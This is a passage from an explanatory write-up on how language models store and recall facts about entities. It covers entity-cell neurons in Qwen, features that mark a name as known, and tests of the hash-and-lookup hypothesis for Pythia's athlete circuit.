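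The injection experiment tests whether the neuron can bring up facts about an entity that the prompt doesn't name. With the name present, the model ranked the first token of a correct answer among its top five for 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. Yona and colleagues took these 109 questions and replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At that token they first inserted an average vector for entities, taken from the neuron's layer. They then set the one neuron to

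$$a_{\text{mean}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{entity}} - a_{\text{mean}}),$$

where $a_{\text{entity}}$ is its activation when the prompt does name the entity and $a_{\text{mean}}$ is its value in the average vector.

With the right neuron, the correct answer was among the top five for 63.3 per cent of the questions. The figure was 1.8 per cent with the average vector alone, and the same with another entity's neuron. Activating five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of the 79 these questions cover.

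The 63.3 per cent is probably too high, because the team tried nine values of $\alpha$, from 1 to 200, and kept the best for each entity. If the right neuron did no better than the controls at any single value, keeping the best of nine would give correct answers to at most $9 \times 1.8$, or about 16, per cent of questions. This selection therefore explains only a small part of the gap. A larger concern is that a value such as 200 pushes the neuron far outside its normal range. The experiment shows that later layers can use the neuron's output vector to find the answer, but an ordinary activation may have a much weaker effect.

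The average vector also contributes by signaling to later layers that the token stands for some entity, so the neuron only has to specify which one. Yona and colleagues similarly describe the injection as moving among existing entity representations rather than constructing one from nothing.

They also warn that scoring only the first token of an answer can reward simple word association. If the neuron for Paris raises the score of "France" regardless of the question, it will pass a test that asks which country Paris is in.

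Neither experiment shows whether the neuron's output vector contains the facts or only a code for the entity, although the team thinks the second is more likely. Researchers could test this by activating the neuron at "X" and replacing the outputs of all later MLPs at that token with their averages. If the model still answered correctly, the facts would have to come from the neuron's own output vector.

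### One word or one identity

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with other forms of some names. Most spelling and phrasing variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. A shared token can't easily explain the Paris result, because a name has different tokens in different scripts. Even though the neuron is in layer 1, it must respond to something that the model has already made similar across languages.

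The complete list of neurons suggests that some of them detect a word rather than an entity. Only four pairs of names in the list end in the same word, and in three of these pairs both names have the same top neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and Empire of Japan. The fourth pair, Mexico and New Mexico, have different neurons. Suppressing the neuron shared by the Madrid pair impaired recall about both the city and the football club, so this neuron can't be specific to one entity. It probably detects "Madrid".

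Of the 200 names, 109 are single words. Many of these are probably single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, so a neuron can detect "Texas" or "London" without combining tokens. People's names with two or more words are a better test of token combination. The neurons for 15 of the 32 such names passed the ablation test, compared with 11 of the 16 for one-word names of people. The neurons for Michael Jackson and Will Smith both passed, even though "Jackson" and "Smith" alone, unlike "Obama", don't come close to identifying one person.

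These two neurons come closest in the study to detecting a combination of common names. Confirming that they do would require measuring their activations on recombined names such as "Will Jackson" and "Michael Smith", which Yona and colleagues did not do. Google DeepMind's measure of non-linear excess could then quantify the effect.

### Other model families

The experiments cover seven models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is Qwen2.5-7B trained further to follow instructions, has the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons pass the ablation test. This shows that the neurons survive further training, but it isn't an independent replication because the model starts from Qwen2.5-7B's weights. In the newer Qwen3-8B, 42 entities have a neuron that passes the ablation test and at least one question that the model answers correctly with the name present.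 For these entities, injecting the right neuron beat the controls, but less clearly and less consistently than in Qwen2.5-7B. The ablation comparison between Obama and Trump was also noisy in Qwen3-8B, so the team used London and Paris instead, which separated more cleanly.

The effect is much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with four models from other families. Here an entity passes the injection test if the answer's probability reaches at least 30 per cent of its value when the name is present and exceeds both controls by a set margin.

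| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The four smaller ablation counts are close together, between 33 and 40, while the injection counts vary a lot. About this many neurons may pass the ablation test in any model, whether or not they have a special role. Ablating random neurons of similar strength would show how many pass by chance. OLMo has the best injection results of the four, but in the published example suppressing its neuron also damaged recall about the control entity. When the team searched with aliases, acronyms and other languages, they found exactly the same neuron in only 30 to 50 per cent of attempts in these four models.

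Yona and colleagues suggest the difference could come from training data, since Qwen is strongest in English and Chinese, but they have not tested this. There seems to be no published replication or critique of their work yet, so the evidence for entity cells comes largely from one model and one study.

### Popular and rare names

They also report that such neurons are more common for popular entities. Their experiments provide little evidence for this because all 200 entities are popular, but there is still good reason to expect it. All 131 trustworthy neurons are in layers 1 to 5, which have about 95,000 neurons in total. English Wikipedia alone has around seven million articles, so these layers could not have a separate neuron for each subject, even if they did nothing else.

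Rare names seem to get a poorer representation. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this on Pythia and Phi models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They fed each model the residual stream from a name's last token, together with a learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. With no other context, the best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly, compared with 9 per cent of random three-token sequences.

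Recovery of a name depended mainly on how often it appears in the Pile, the public text collection on which Pythia was trained, and less on its number of tokens. For frequent names, the residual stream at the last token in the middle layers was usually enough to recover the whole name. For rare names it often wasn't, and the model needed to copy from the original sentence. With the sentence available, accuracy reached 93 per cent.

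Part of the frequency effect may come from guessing a name's earlier tokens from its last one. "Barack" can be guessed from "Obama", for example, and such guesses are easier for frequent names. In Phi-2, the learned vector recovered 33 per cent of names from the last token's embedding alone. It recovered 64 per cent from the stream in the middle layers, so the layers do add information about the earlier tokens. But Morand and colleagues' results don't show whether this improvement is larger for frequent names once guesses are taken out. The results also concern whole vectors, so they don't show whether a model builds the vector for a frequent name with one dedicated neuron or with hundreds of shared ones.

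A subject's popularity also affects the kinds of mistakes a model makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided Llama 3 8B's answers into correct ones, wrong ones that draw on the model's associations with the subject, and wrong ones unconnected to the subject. For the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia, 5 per cent of answers were correct, 1 per cent were errors that drew on associations and 94 per cent were unconnected errors. For the most viewed, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. The model therefore has more to retrieve for a popular name, but some of what it retrieves is wrong.

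The popularity effect is larger in some models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a proxy for popularity. It found that DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.354 for the least popular entities to 0.472 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed at about 0.09 regardless of popularity.

### Features that mark a name as known

Models also have internal signals for whether a name is familiar at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. They asked the model for several attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if it gave none. For each feature $j$ at the name's last token, they computed the score

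$$s_j = (\text{share of known entities that activate } j) - (\text{share of unknown entities that activate } j),$$

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. To find features that work across categories, they took each feature's lowest score over the four entity types and picked the feature for which this was highest. One such feature activates on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine". Its counterpart activates on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

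These features influence whether the model answers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, with random features as a control. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to attention heads in later layers that fetch attributes. These heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduces that attention even for a known name.

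In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features related to Michael Jordan that activate more general "known answer" features, which suppress the model's default refusal. The "known answer" features stay inactive for the invented name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated them anyway, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Activating the "unknown name" features, however, was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. All these features belong to a replacement network that approximates the model's MLPs, so they do not show that Haiku has a neuron for Michael Jordan.

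A known-entity feature can't select the right facts, because it responds the same way to a known basketball player and a known city. An entity cell, by contrast, responds to one entity. The two may work in sequence, since Qwen's entity cells are in the first six layers, whereas the features that best separate known from unknown names appear around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. A model can have the features without many entity cells. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced their findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but Yona and colleagues, using the instruction-tuned version, found only five entities that passed both of their tests.

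### Entity cells and the athlete circuit

Google DeepMind's tests on Pythia 2.8B seem to contradict the Qwen results. If one Pythia neuron gave access to facts about Michael Jordan, replacing its activation with an average should have damaged all nine facts the team tested. Instead, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. Yona and colleagues didn't include Jordan among their 200 entities or test any Pythia model, so no experiment compares the two results directly.

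Name frequency alone can't explain the difference. It might explain why most of the 1,500 athletes would lack entity cells, since many of them are little known, but Jordan is as famous as most of the people in the Qwen study. Model family is a more plausible explanation, because it made a large difference in Yona and colleagues' comparison. It is unclear which feature of a family matters. All seven of their models have gated MLPs and Pythia doesn't, but four of the seven gave weak results, so gating is not enough to produce entity cells.

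Distinguishing between triggering a representation and storing attributes resolves part of the conflict. In Pythia, most of the non-linear excess in the neurons that write the sport came from earlier MLPs. An entity cell in layer 2 or 3 that wrote only a code for the name would produce this pattern. But it would not explain the low correlations between Jordan's facts, because every fact would still depend on that code.

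The remaining possibility is that the two interventions differ too much in strength. If 20 neurons in Pythia each wrote a twentieth of Jordan's code, replacing one with its average would have only a small effect on any fact, which unrelated effects of other neurons could hide. Multiplying one by $-3$ would remove a fifth of the code. Google DeepMind's method could therefore miss a code shared among neurons, while Yona and colleagues' method could make one of the larger contributors look like the only one.

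Running both interventions on both models would distinguish between these explanations. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could also count how often each athlete's name appears in it. They could then apply the stability score to all 1,500 athletes and check whether the share of neurons that pass the tests falls as names become rarer.

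## The hash-and-lookup hypothesis and its tests

A layer can represent a person without a neuron dedicated to that person if many neurons together encode the name. Google DeepMind based its second hypothesis about the athlete circuit, hash and lookup, on this idea. Under this hypothesis, the circuit's first MLP layers turn the sum of two token vectors into a code that looks unrelated to the code of any other name, even one that shares a token. Later MLP layers map the codes of known people to their attributes.

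### Why a scrambled code helps

A sum of token vectors makes names look alike whenever they share a token. If all token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, Michael Jordan and Michael Smith have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although a shared first name is no reason to expect the same sport. If a neuron's input vector is the sum of the vectors of all known baseball players, its dot product with any name is the number of baseball players with that first name plus the number with that surname. If 20 baseball players are called Michael, a basketball player called Michael gets at least 20, while a baseball player who shares neither name with anyone gets 2. A better input vector can reduce such errors but, by the threshold argument, can't remove all of them.

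Random codes would largely avoid the problem. Suppose each name has a random code of length 1 in Pythia's 2,560 dimensions. Two codes then typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A neuron whose input vector is the sum of 500 baseball players' codes gets an input of 1 from a player's own code, plus interference from the others with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{500/2560} = 0.44$. For any other athlete it gets only the interference. It would rank a randomly chosen baseball player above a randomly chosen other athlete roughly 95 per cent of the time. The baseball neuron in layer 5 does so 89 per cent of the time, so a simple lookup neuron could be about as accurate without reserving a neuron or direction for any particular player.

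The hypothesis takes its name from computing. A hash function turns any input into a code that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A hash table uses the code to decide where to store an item and where to find it again. Google DeepMind uses "hash" to mean the function, so the first stage corresponds to the hash function and the two stages together to the hash table. The function contains no facts. It produces a code for Michael Duncan just as it does for Michael Jordan, but the table has an entry only for Jordan. In the network, the facts would be in the weights of the later layers. The team therefore calls lookup the "hard" part, and expected that an MLP with random weights would be decent at hashing.

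A computer's hash table normally stores each name next to its entry and checks that the name being looked up matches. The network's lookup layers have no separate check, so an unknown name gives a weak, noisy answer that depends on which known codes its own code resembles.

It is easiest to see how a layer with random weights could hash if each neuron squares its input. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses an MLP memory with this activation function, and the memory takes a sum of two token embeddings as its input, as the effective model does. For a neuron with input vector $w$ and a name with token vectors $a$ and $b$,

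$$\big(w \cdot (a+b)\big)^2 = (w\cdot a)^2 + (w \cdot b)^2 + 2\,(w\cdot a)(w\cdot b).$$

The last term depends on the pair of tokens. For a second name with the same first name and another surname $b'$, it is $2(w\cdot a)(w\cdot b')$. If the input vectors are random and the embeddings perpendicular, $w \cdot b$ and $w \cdot b'$ have unrelated signs, so the two names' pair terms agree in sign for about half the neurons. Over a wide layer, these parts of the codes are therefore nearly perpendicular. The complete outputs still overlap because both contain $(w\cdot a)^2$. Pythia's GELU neurons have no formula this simple, but they also respond to a pair in ways that the separate tokens don't predict.

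### The strong and partial forms

The strong form of the hypothesis makes three testable claims. The first is that the hashing layers treat known and unknown names the same way. The second is that these layers contain no information about an athlete's sport beyond what the tokens already provide. The third is that they are separate from the lookup layers, though the team considers this only a weak prediction.

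Google DeepMind never expected the strong form to be exactly true. If a network began with a pure hash, a few steps of training would probably make the codes of known people more prominent and further from other codes. The partial form allows for this. Under it, the circuit is mostly hash and lookup, but the hashing layers already contain some linearly readable information about the sport, which the lookup layers significantly reinforce.

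Some current descriptions keep two stages but not the hash. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents an idealised case in which the MLP layers combine a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature into a "Michael Jordan" feature and then retrieve facts about him. A single MLP could do both. For known names, this is hard to distinguish from hashing. If every known person has a feature direction and superposition makes these directions nearly perpendicular, they look just like hash codes. The two accounts differ on names that don't belong to anyone the model has learned about. A hash would give these names codes too, but there would be no reason for the model to learn a feature for each of them.

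### A worked example with one neuron

Four names and one neuron are enough to show the two stages. Let $u$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 if it is Tim, and let $v$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 if it is Duncan. The neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2u + v - 1).$$

A later layer computes $r = 1 - 3u - v + 2h$, which should be 1 for the two basketball players and 0 for the recombined names.

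| Name | $u$ | $v$ | $2u+v-1$ | $h$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $1-3-1+4=1$ |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | $1-0-0+0=1$ |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1-3-0+2=0$ |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1-0-1+0=0$ |

The neuron activates for both Michaels, more strongly for Michael Jordan, and outputs 0 for both Tim Duncan and Tim Jordan, so it is not an AND detector. Someone who looked only at the names that activate it would probably label it "Michael". But a linear function of $u$, $v$ and the neuron's output can separate the basketball players from the other names, which no linear function of $u$ and $v$ alone can do.

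The neuron does the hashing. Its output $h$, together with $u$ and $v$, which remain in the residual stream, gives each name a code $(u, v, h)$ that contains nothing about basketball. The readout $r$ then looks up the fact from this code. Only its weights store who plays basketball, and different weights would read different facts from the same codes. For example, $h - u$ is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names, while $3u + v - 2h$ picks out the two recombined names. Some readout exists for any values one might assign to the four names.

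Before hashing, the four names form a parallelogram, so the midpoint between the two real players is also the midpoint between the recombined names. With $h$ included, the midpoints are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ respectively, so the neuron breaks the linear structure by separating them along $h$. The codes are still far from perpendicular, since the cosine between Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan is 0.87. To make codes for thousands of names nearly perpendicular, a layer would need many neurons, each with a different mixture of tokens.

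The neuron's non-linear excess for Michael and Jordan is $2 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 1$, the same as for an AND gate. A positive excess therefore shows only that a unit's response to the pair differs from the sum of its responses to the tokens, not that the unit is a name detector.

The example may also explain the low correlations between the nine facts about Michael Jordan. Removing $h$ changes each readout by an amount that depends on that readout's weight for $h$. In a hashing network with thousands of such neurons, the readouts for sport and team would use the same code but weight its neurons differently. Knowing how much a neuron matters for the sport would then tell us little about how much it matters for the team. In the lookup layers, Google DeepMind expected separate neurons for separate facts, such as one for basketball players and another for members of Chicago teams.

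### Reading the sport after each layer

If early layers only hash, a linear probe should predict the sport no better from their output than from the tokens, and accuracy should increase sharply only after the hashing layers. Google DeepMind ran the effective model on two-token names and trained a logistic regression probe on the residual stream after each layer. The team repeated this for ten random splits into training and test names because the dataset is small and the results are noisy. With 100 test names and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, for example, chance alone would move the measured accuracy by about 5 points.

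A probe that has overfitted to its training names can't classify a new name whose code is perpendicular to all of theirs. Accuracy on unseen names therefore measures what players of the same sport have in common, which is information a pure hash wouldn't add.

Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. It was about 50 per cent for the summed tokens, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three sports. The loss and the probes on the complete model showed similar patterns. The main feature of the curve that fits the hypothesis is a significant increase between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 specialises more in lookup. The baseball neuron, which is in layer 5, explains only part of this increase.

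The team concludes that the early layers don't do pure hashing that ignores the data. The probe's improvement above 50 per cent in layers 2 to 4 is evidence against this strong form of the hypothesis. Strictly, the baseline is 50 per cent, not 33, because the residual stream carries the token sum through every layer, and a hash wouldn't remove it. The token sum helps the probe because some tokens occur in few athletes' names, or because a name's cultural origin hints at a sport. Google DeepMind calls such hints "rules of thumb".

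Another possible explanation for this improvement is that a random non-linear layer can make hints that depend on both tokens easier for a linear probe to read, even if the layer stores no facts. Running the same probe on layers with shuffled weights would measure this effect. The team used such a control for a different experiment but doesn't report one for the probe. Hints alone seem unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the circuit reaches about 85 per cent by layer 6 and a first name and surname, taken separately, rarely identify an athlete's sport.

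A smooth curve also fits hypotheses other than partial hashing. Google DeepMind suggests that a network trained to memorise may resemble bagging, which combines many weak classifiers whose errors are unrelated. Each neuron would classify the sport poorly but their summed outputs would classify it well, so accuracy would rise gradually across layers. The simplest version, in which all neurons work in parallel, is hard to reconcile with the path experiments, because cutting the connections between MLP layers damaged performance. A version in which later neurons also use the outputs of earlier ones would avoid this problem, but it would closely resemble partial hashing.

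### Known and unknown names

A pure hash should also produce outputs of the same size whether or not a name belongs to anyone. To test this, Google DeepMind combined every single-token first name in its athlete dataset with every single-token surname, sorted the results into known and unknown names, and compared the length (norm) of each MLP layer's output. Known names had noticeably larger outputs in the complete model, and the effective model gave similar results. Some "unknown" names probably belong to real people, but the team checked a few with a search engine and didn't expect this to change the result much.

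The difference was present even in MLP 1, which surprised the team because the circuit can find the sport without this layer. One possible reason is that MLP 1 seems to help mark names as belonging to athletes, which would require it to distinguish some known names from unknown ones.

This is evidence against the strong form, but it is not conclusive. A hash could process frequent token pairs more efficiently than rare ones and still ignore what the names mean. Individual tokens could also cause part of the difference. A first name such as Michael occurs in many athletes' names, so it makes up a larger share of the known names than of the unknown ones. If the MLPs produce larger outputs for such tokens, the known names would have larger outputs even under a pure hash. A better test would compare Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the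 same four tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues tested their known-entity and unknown-entity features on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity features activated more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often, though some titles may overlap with phrases in the training text. These features are in the middle layers, much later than MLP 1 in Pythia, but they had to work for several types of entity. An early layer could distinguish known athletes from unknown ones without such a general feature.

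### How much linear structure remains

The fourth prediction, and the one that came out in favour of hashing, is that the early layers break the linear structure of the summed tokens. Google DeepMind took two known names, $A$ and $B$, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and exchanged their surnames to get the unknown names $C$ and $D$. If an MLP layer were linear, the midpoint of its outputs for $A$ and $B$ would be the same as the midpoint for $C$ and $D$. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by a baseline distance, in which two arbitrary unknown names $C'$ and $D'$ replace $C$ and $D$:

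$$R = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(A)+\mathrm{MLP}(B)-\mathrm{MLP}(C)-\mathrm{MLP}(D)\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(A)+\mathrm{MLP}(B)-\mathrm{MLP}(C')-\mathrm{MLP}(D')\rVert}.$$

A linear layer gives $R = 0$. If the layer breaks the structure completely, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have no more in common with the two real players than random names do, and $R$ is close to 1. The numerator is the same non-linear excess as before, but computed for a whole output vector and four names instead of one neuron and about 10,000 names.

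For most MLP layers, $R$ was between 0.6 and 0.7, and it was slightly lower for MLP 2 than for MLPs 3 to 6. In the residual stream, $R$ started at 0, because the input to MLP 2 is a sum by construction, then rose to about 0.3 after layer 2 and 0.5 after layer 6.

These ratios can make the structure seem more broken than it is. Suppose each output is the sum of an overall average, a part $\alpha$ for the first name, a part $\beta$ for the surname and a part $\gamma$ for the pair. In the numerator of $R$ the parts for single tokens cancel, and only the pair parts remain. In the denominator nothing cancels, because the names share no tokens. If the parts are unrelated to each other and of similar size for all names, then

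$$R^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert^2}{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2+\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\lVert\gamma\rVert^2}.$$

$R^2$ is therefore roughly the share of the variation between names that belongs to the pair and not to either token.

| Measured on | $R$ | Approximate share due to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of MLPs 2 to 6 | 0.6–0.7 | 36–49% |
| MLP outputs with shuffled weights | 0.2–0.4 | 4–16% |
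| Residual stream after layer 2 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | 0.5 | 25% |

On this estimate, the separate tokens account for most of the variation in every row. If their 75 per cent share after layer 6 divides evenly between first name and surname, two people with the same first name have a cosine of about 0.375 once the average is subtracted, compared with 0.5 for the raw sum. The stream as a whole is therefore far from the nearly perpendicular codes in the definition. Later neurons may work without such codes, since they can subtract the parts that belong to single tokens, as the readout in the worked example does with $u$ and $v$. The partial form of the hypothesis could then be true even though most of the stream is not a hash.

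MLPs are non-linear functions, so it is not surprising that trained ones break linear structure. The comparison with shuffled weights is more informative. Google DeepMind expected randomly initialised MLPs to do as well as trained ones, but shuffling the weights and biases reduced $R$ to between 0.2 and 0.4. The team takes this as a sign that breaking linear structure is a function of these layers rather than a by-product. However, shuffling also destroys the match between the neurons' input vectors and the directions in which names differ, so shuffled neurons may receive weaker signals and operate where GELU is nearly linear. The control shows that training made the layers more non-linear for names, but not that hashing was the reason.

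In a second control, the team began with two unknown names instead of two known ones, and the results didn't change significantly. A layer that only contained detectors for known people would produce pair-specific output for their names and little for anyone else's. The MLPs seem to produce it for all names, as a hash would. This is the best evidence in the series that the early layers do something like hashing. The result is compatible with the larger outputs for known names, because $R$ compares distances with a baseline and doesn't depend on the overall size of the outputs.

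### An experiment that turned out to be misleading

The last test concerned the baseball neuron in layer 5. If it does lookup, it should use information specific to each player. If layers 2 to 4 have already written a representation of baseball that all the players share, the neuron may only amplify it.

To separate these possibilities, Google DeepMind tried to remove everything an athlete has in common with the others. For each athlete, the team took the component of the residual stream perpendicular to the space spanned by the vectors of all other athletes. These roughly 1,500 vectors span about 60 per cent of the 2,560 dimensions, so a remainder always exists. On the remainders, the baseball neuron had a ROC AUC of about 60 per cent for baseball players, much lower than on the complete stream but significantly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. One member of the team initially took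 this as support for lookup, reasoning that the remainder could contain only information about the individual.

That reasoning fails because the projection doesn't remove all shared information. Suppose every baseball player's stream consists only of a common baseball direction plus a lot of random noise. Because of the noise, even 1,500 samples don't span the common direction exactly. Part of it remains after the projection, and the neuron can still respond to it.

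A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let the common direction have length $m$, measured in standard deviations of the noise in each dimension. With $n$ athletes in $d$ dimensions, of whom $k$ play baseball, the share of the direction's squared length that survives the projection is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{k m^2 + n}{d-n}}.$$

If $m = 0$, this is the share of dimensions left over, or 41 per cent for $d = 2560$ and $n = 1500$. If $m = 1.7$, a neuron that reads the direction has an AUC of about 88 per cent on the complete stream, close to the baseball neuron's. With 500 baseball players, 26 per cent of the direction's squared length then survives, and the neuron's AUC on the remainders is about 73 per cent. A stream with no information about individual players could therefore give a higher AUC than the 60 per cent the team measured. Real noise is not equally large in all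 dimensions, so the two values aren't directly comparable, but the result doesn't favour lookup over amplification. The team published the experiment as a warning to others.

### Evidence from other models

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on another model, but some later findings bear on the hypothesis. Busigin and Pinter found that early layers distinguish between token pairs the model can join and pairs it can't, which the strong form of the hypothesis implies they shouldn't. Their early-layer probe for successful joins had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words in all twelve models, and 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. However, the lookup may already have begun by the layer they probed. The last token alone may also be enough to predict whether a join succeeds, since a single letter such as "n" is rarely a good ending to join.

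When Llama 2 7B fails to join two tokens, it seems to fall back on the last one. It continues "media" and "n" with "ation", as if the "n" started a new word, and it treats the "d" after "advance" the same way. A hash that scrambled the pair completely would leave no trace of the "n" on its own. This behavior is consistent with the large share of token-specific information that remains in Pythia's residual stream.

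A hash function gives similar inputs unrelated codes, so hashing should also put a misspelled "Barack Obama" as far from the correct spelling as any other name. But Yona and colleagues found that most variants of Obama's name lead to the same entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid also share a neuron, although a hash should keep names with a common token apart. A hash in layer 0 could reproduce these results if a later lookup mapped each variant to the same neuron, but the model would have to learn every variant separately, including misspellings that are rare in its training text. A simpler explanation is that Qwen's early layers preserve some similarity between related names. The evidence is weaker in the other model families.

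Networks built to store facts provide less direct evidence. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics* also reports that pretrained MLPs behave similarly to its constructed memory on a recall task, but this doesn't establish that they use a hash. Other work, such as Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), constructs MLPs that store a given set of facts instead of analysing trained models. Such constructions can show what an MLP is able to do, but not what Pythia learned.

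### What would refute the partial form

The partial form is difficult to refute because it is compatible with almost every result that contradicts the strong form. Sport information in the hashing layers counts as the linearly readable part, and larger outputs for known names count as the effect of training on the hash. The baseball neuron counts as lookup, and any amplification it does counts as reinforcement. Even if the linear structure is only half broken, the circuit still counts as mostly hash and lookup, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how much hashing is enough or where it ends. Google DeepMind describes this as a general problem, since each hypothesis the team falsified has similar versions that are often harder to test.

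Replacing MLPs 2 to 4 with a fixed random hash and training MLPs 5 and 6 to recover each athlete's sport would not be a good test. MLPs 5 and 6 have about 100 million weights, enough to memorise the sports of 1,500 athletes from almost any input that distinguishes them, so success would show only that hash and lookup can work.

A better test would show which part of the stream the later layers depend on. The experimenter would use the grid of first names and surnames to split each name's stream after layer 4 into an average, a part for each token and a part for the pair. They would then remove from the pair part the directions that predict the sport, until no probe can predict the sport of unseen names better from the remainder than from the tokens. The remainder is the name's code, if there is one. The experimenter would then copy George Brett's code into a run about Tim Duncan, leaving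 everything else in place, including Duncan's tokens and any basketball signal from the early layers.

If the hash-and-lookup hypothesis is right, layers 5 and 6 should now add evidence for baseball. If they still added evidence for basketball in most such swaps, they would be amplifying the early signal or reading the tokens directly, and the code would have little effect. Because the hypothesis doesn't say where hashing ends, the experiment would need repeating after layers 2, 3 and 5. If the code had little effect at all of these points, the partial form would be false for Pythia. A mixed result would at least help quantify "mostly".

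The orthogonal-remainder experiment illustrates a weakness of the method. Removing too few directions would leave sport information in the code, while removing too many could leave the code with no information at all, so that swapping codes had no effect simply because they were empty. The experimenter would have to check that the remaining code still identifies individual names and no longer predicts the sport of unseen names.

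Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many stages of training, which allows another test. Google DeepMind expects training to build knowledge of real names into the hashing layers, even if those layers begin as a pure hash. If so, the layerwise probe should find the sport in layers 5 and 6 of early copies, but in layers 2 to 4 only in later copies. If the sport became readable in layers 2 to 4 just as early, it would be hard to argue that those layers were ever mainly a hash.

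## Networks given a hash-and-lookup mechanism by design

The experiments on Pythia don't settle how far its early layers hash a name before they look anything up. Researchers can also build a network around a known lookup mechanism and study how well it works. Some calculate the weights of a single MLP so that it stores a chosen set of facts. Others train a language model together with a separate table of vectors and use a fixed hash of the last few tokens to pick entries from it. These networks can show what a mechanism can do and what resources it needs, but a model trained without the built-in mechanism may get the same answers in another way.

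### Calculating an MLP's weights

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, represent a set of facts as a list of key vectors, each with a value vector that it should lead to. An MLP stores the facts if its output for every key has a larger dot product with the correct value vector than with any other. In a language model, this would make the correct token the most likely one. Their network is

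$$g(x) = D\,E\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ax)\big).$$

The encoder turns a key into the code for its value. Each of its gated neurons multiplies two projections of the key, one computed with $G$ and passed through $\sigma$, the other computed with $A$. The matrix $E$ then sums groups of neurons to give a code of $m$ numbers. The decoder $D$ expands the code into a full-length output. Since $D$ and $E$ can be multiplied into a single matrix, the network has the form of an ordinary gated MLP.

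The simplest encoder uses keys that resemble two-token names. Suppose there are $d$ tokens, and token $i$ has a vector $e_i$ with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The key for the ordered pair $(i,j)$ is "two-hot", meaning that it has two non-zero entries: it is $e_i - e_j$, the first token minus the second. Let $G$ be the identity matrix and $\sigma$ be ReLU. ReLU removes the $-1$, so only neuron $i$ stays active. To make the layer return a chosen number $h(i,j)$, Dugan and colleagues set $A_{ii} = 0$ and $A_{ij} = -h(i,j)$. The neuron's second reading is then

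$$A_{ii} - A_{ij} = h(i,j).$$

The neuron for "Michael" works like a row of a table with one entry per surname. If $h$ is 1 for basketball players, this row has a 1 for Jordan and a 0 for Duncan, and the row for "Tim" has the reverse. The two-hot keys obey the same identity as summed token vectors, so no linear function could separate the real players from the recombined names, but the gate's multiplication can. The minus sign records token order, since with $e_i + e_j$, "Tim Duncan" and "Duncan Tim" would have the same key. Pythia avoids this problem by having separate vectors for first names and surnames.

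This version is a lookup without a hash. For each number in the code it needs a weight for every possible pair of tokens, which is too many for a real vocabulary. For other keys, Dugan and colleagues choose $G$ at random and solve for $A$. To produce one number $c_i$ of the code for each key $k_i$, the neurons must satisfy

$$\sum_r \sigma(g_r \cdot k_i)\,(a_r \cdot k_i) = c_i,$$

where $g_r$ and $a_r$ are the rows of $G$ and $A$ for neuron $r$. Because $G$ is fixed, these are linear equations in the entries of $A$. Each neuron supplies $d$ unknowns, so $F$ keys need only about $F/d$ neurons for each number in the code.

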